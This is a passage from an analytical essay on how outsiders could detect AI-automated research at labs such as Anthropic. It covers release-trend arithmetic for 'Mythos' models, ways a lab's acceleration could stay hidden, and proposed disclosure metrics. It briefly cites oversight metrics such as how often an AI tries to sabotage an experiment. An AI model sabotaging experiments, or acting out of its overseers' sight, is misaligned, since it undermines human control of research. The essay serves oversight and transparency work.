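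Some of that change could also be an artefact of which models are included. If the earlier part of the series contains only released models, adding unreleased ones at the end means comparing public models from 2024 with internal models from 2026. Raising the end of a one-year trend by 1.6 points could add a point or two to the yearly slope. Dating every model from its first use inside the company would remove the problem.

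Comparing Mythos models with each other is cleaner, because moving to a larger tier can't explain improvement within the tier. By dprkay's estimate, the Mythos models have been improving by 27 to 29 points a year. They cover only a few months, and Anthropic may have used more training compute on each new one. Still, this trend is better evidence of a lasting change than the original jump to Mythos, which a bigger model and ordinary human research can mostly explain. If the next few Mythos models kept improving at that rate with little growth in training compute, that would be strong evidence of faster software progress.

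Even then, the slope wouldn't show who found the improvements. METR quoted one Anthropic researcher who favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

### High automation behind ordinary releases

A lab could automate much of its research while its public models went on improving at the old rate. Withholding models is the obvious way this could happen, but it has to get steadily more severe to keep working. A constant release lag shifts the whole trend later without making it flatter. If the lag is changing:

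public pace = research pace × (1 − yearly growth in the lag, in years)

For research advancing at 29 points a year to look like 15.3 points a year in model releases, the lag between research and release would have to grow by 5.7 months every year. After two years, a lab that started with a six-month lag would be selling models based on research almost a year and a half old, and it would lose business to competitors. Over a single year, though, a lab could hide most of a doubling in the pace of research by holding back one or two models.

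Safety delays work the same way. If a lab moving at 29 points a year postponed a release by three months, its best public model would be about seven points behind where it would otherwise have been, or nearly half a year of progress at the old pace. The next release would look like a sudden jump, even though the research had moved steadily.

Fixed training times only briefly delay the first signs of faster research. Once a lab trains each new model with the extra improvements, customers see a bigger gain from each release, with releases still coming at the usual intervals.

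Diminishing returns could hide automation for much longer. Suppose ideas get harder to find, so that a lab must double its research effort each year to keep the same pace, but its research staff grows only 1.5x a year. AI then has to raise the staff's uplift by a third every year just to prevent a slowdown. After three years the uplift would have grown 2.4-fold, and the public trend would still be a straight line. Google's steady index could be an example of this, since AI writes most of the company's production code.

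METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, according to Lorica. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence is or whether it would apply to Google.

A lab might also use its software gains to make models cheaper. With a 9x improvement in a year, it could use a factor of three to make its best model more capable and the other factor of three to cut the cost of training and running models. Its best model would then improve as if software had progressed at the normal 3x. Anyone watching for automation should therefore track the cost of a fixed level of capability as well as the top score.

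### Disclosures that would explain more than releases do

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects. Several are about human oversight, such as how often AI-written research code contains defects or how often an AI tries to sabotage an experiment. Examining a released model wouldn't reveal these. The metrics below could help explain a change in the pace of releases.

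| Metric | What it could help establish | Where the data could come from or go |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Whether better software or more compute improved the models | Company reports or an industry-wide total |
| Division of compute among research activities | Whether the lab is running more experiments or more agents | Confidential reports to governments; outside estimates |
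| Number and seniority of researchers | Whether hiring explains the speed-up | Company records; outside estimates |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work AI has taken over | Tracking software inside companies |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether the lab is replacing labour with computing | Confidential reports to governments |
| AI's role in major decisions | Whether people still direct the research | Staff surveys; confidential reports to governments |

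Compute efficiency is probably the most useful of these for interpreting releases, but the unit Chan and colleagues propose, the yearly percentage reduction in the compute needed for a given score, could mislead. If the yearly improvement went from 3x to 9x, the pace would have doubled, but the reported reduction would go from 67% to 89%, which looks like a modest change. Compute multipliers would show the doubling much more clearly.

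Compute's share of spending is weaker evidence. If a lab spends $80 million on compute and $20 million on staff, a 30% rise in chip prices lifts compute's share from 80% to 84% without any automation.

Time records, by contrast, would make figures that labs already publish more useful. Kwa (2026) estimated researchers' uplift from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person, assuming that they used to spend half their time coding. In the simplest version of the calculation, the result depends heavily on that share:

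30% of time on coding: 8^0.3 = 1.9x

70% of time on coding: 8^0.7 = 4.3x

Anthropic could replace the assumption with a measurement. Outsiders would still need to know how much of the extra code was useful, which is one reason Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together.

Participants in the CSET workshop at Georgetown were more doubtful about how much data can resolve. Toner and colleagues report that experts disagree partly because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so they may still disagree after seeing new data. An extreme acceleration might therefore be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Toner and colleagues still recommend collecting indicators more systematically and adopting well-designed transparency measures.

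Even with METR's access at Anthropic, the evidence had several plausible explanations. Forecasts would help to choose between them. A lab could tell an auditor what it expects from its next three models if reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, and what it expects if AI assistance did. The auditor could then check each explanation against the results, and nobody could adjust the forecasts afterwards. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic already gave METR forecasts of a future model's metrics.

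The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is concerned with what evidence would help governments and the public keep track of automated AI research. Its *Technical primer*, published on November 30, 2026, warns that faster research could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks and develop safeguards. This supports frequent disclosure, because if a lab doubled its pace, an annual report could miss as much progress as the lab used to make in two years. AISI also notes that as AI does more of the work, each generation of AI has more influence on the next. This influence could grow while a lab's releases looked normal, so governments would need to know what agents may do without approval. The lists of AI permissions proposed by Chan and colleagues would provide that information.

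Some disclosures have already gone beyond what a normal release provides. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI research abilities (METR, 2026). METR also had ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. With that many scores, an evaluator could check whether a model improved mainly on well-known public tests, which would suggest that the lab had tuned it to them. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, so the arrangement was not fully independent.

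Public records of discoveries provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the labs. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush at METR examined these records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped up discovery. Such records can show AI contributing to research before the next model comes out, although a run of mathematical discoveries wouldn't mean that a lab was improving its models faster.

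Todd suggests watching the price of computing. An H100 rents for around $2 an hour, and he estimates it can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI could fully replace remote workers, companies would bid for chips until the price approached the value of the work, which he puts at roughly $50 an hour. A 30% rise is far smaller than that, and ordinary demand for coding agents could explain it.

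Three of the figures labs now keep private would do the most to clear up the ambiguities in the Mythos case: each model's training compute, the date its pretraining began and the date staff first used it. To learn how much AI had contributed, outsiders would also need an account of whether people, AI or both proposed and tested the year's largest compute multipliers. A lab worried about helping competitors could give the full account to an auditor and publish only how many multipliers people found, how many AI found and how many they found together.
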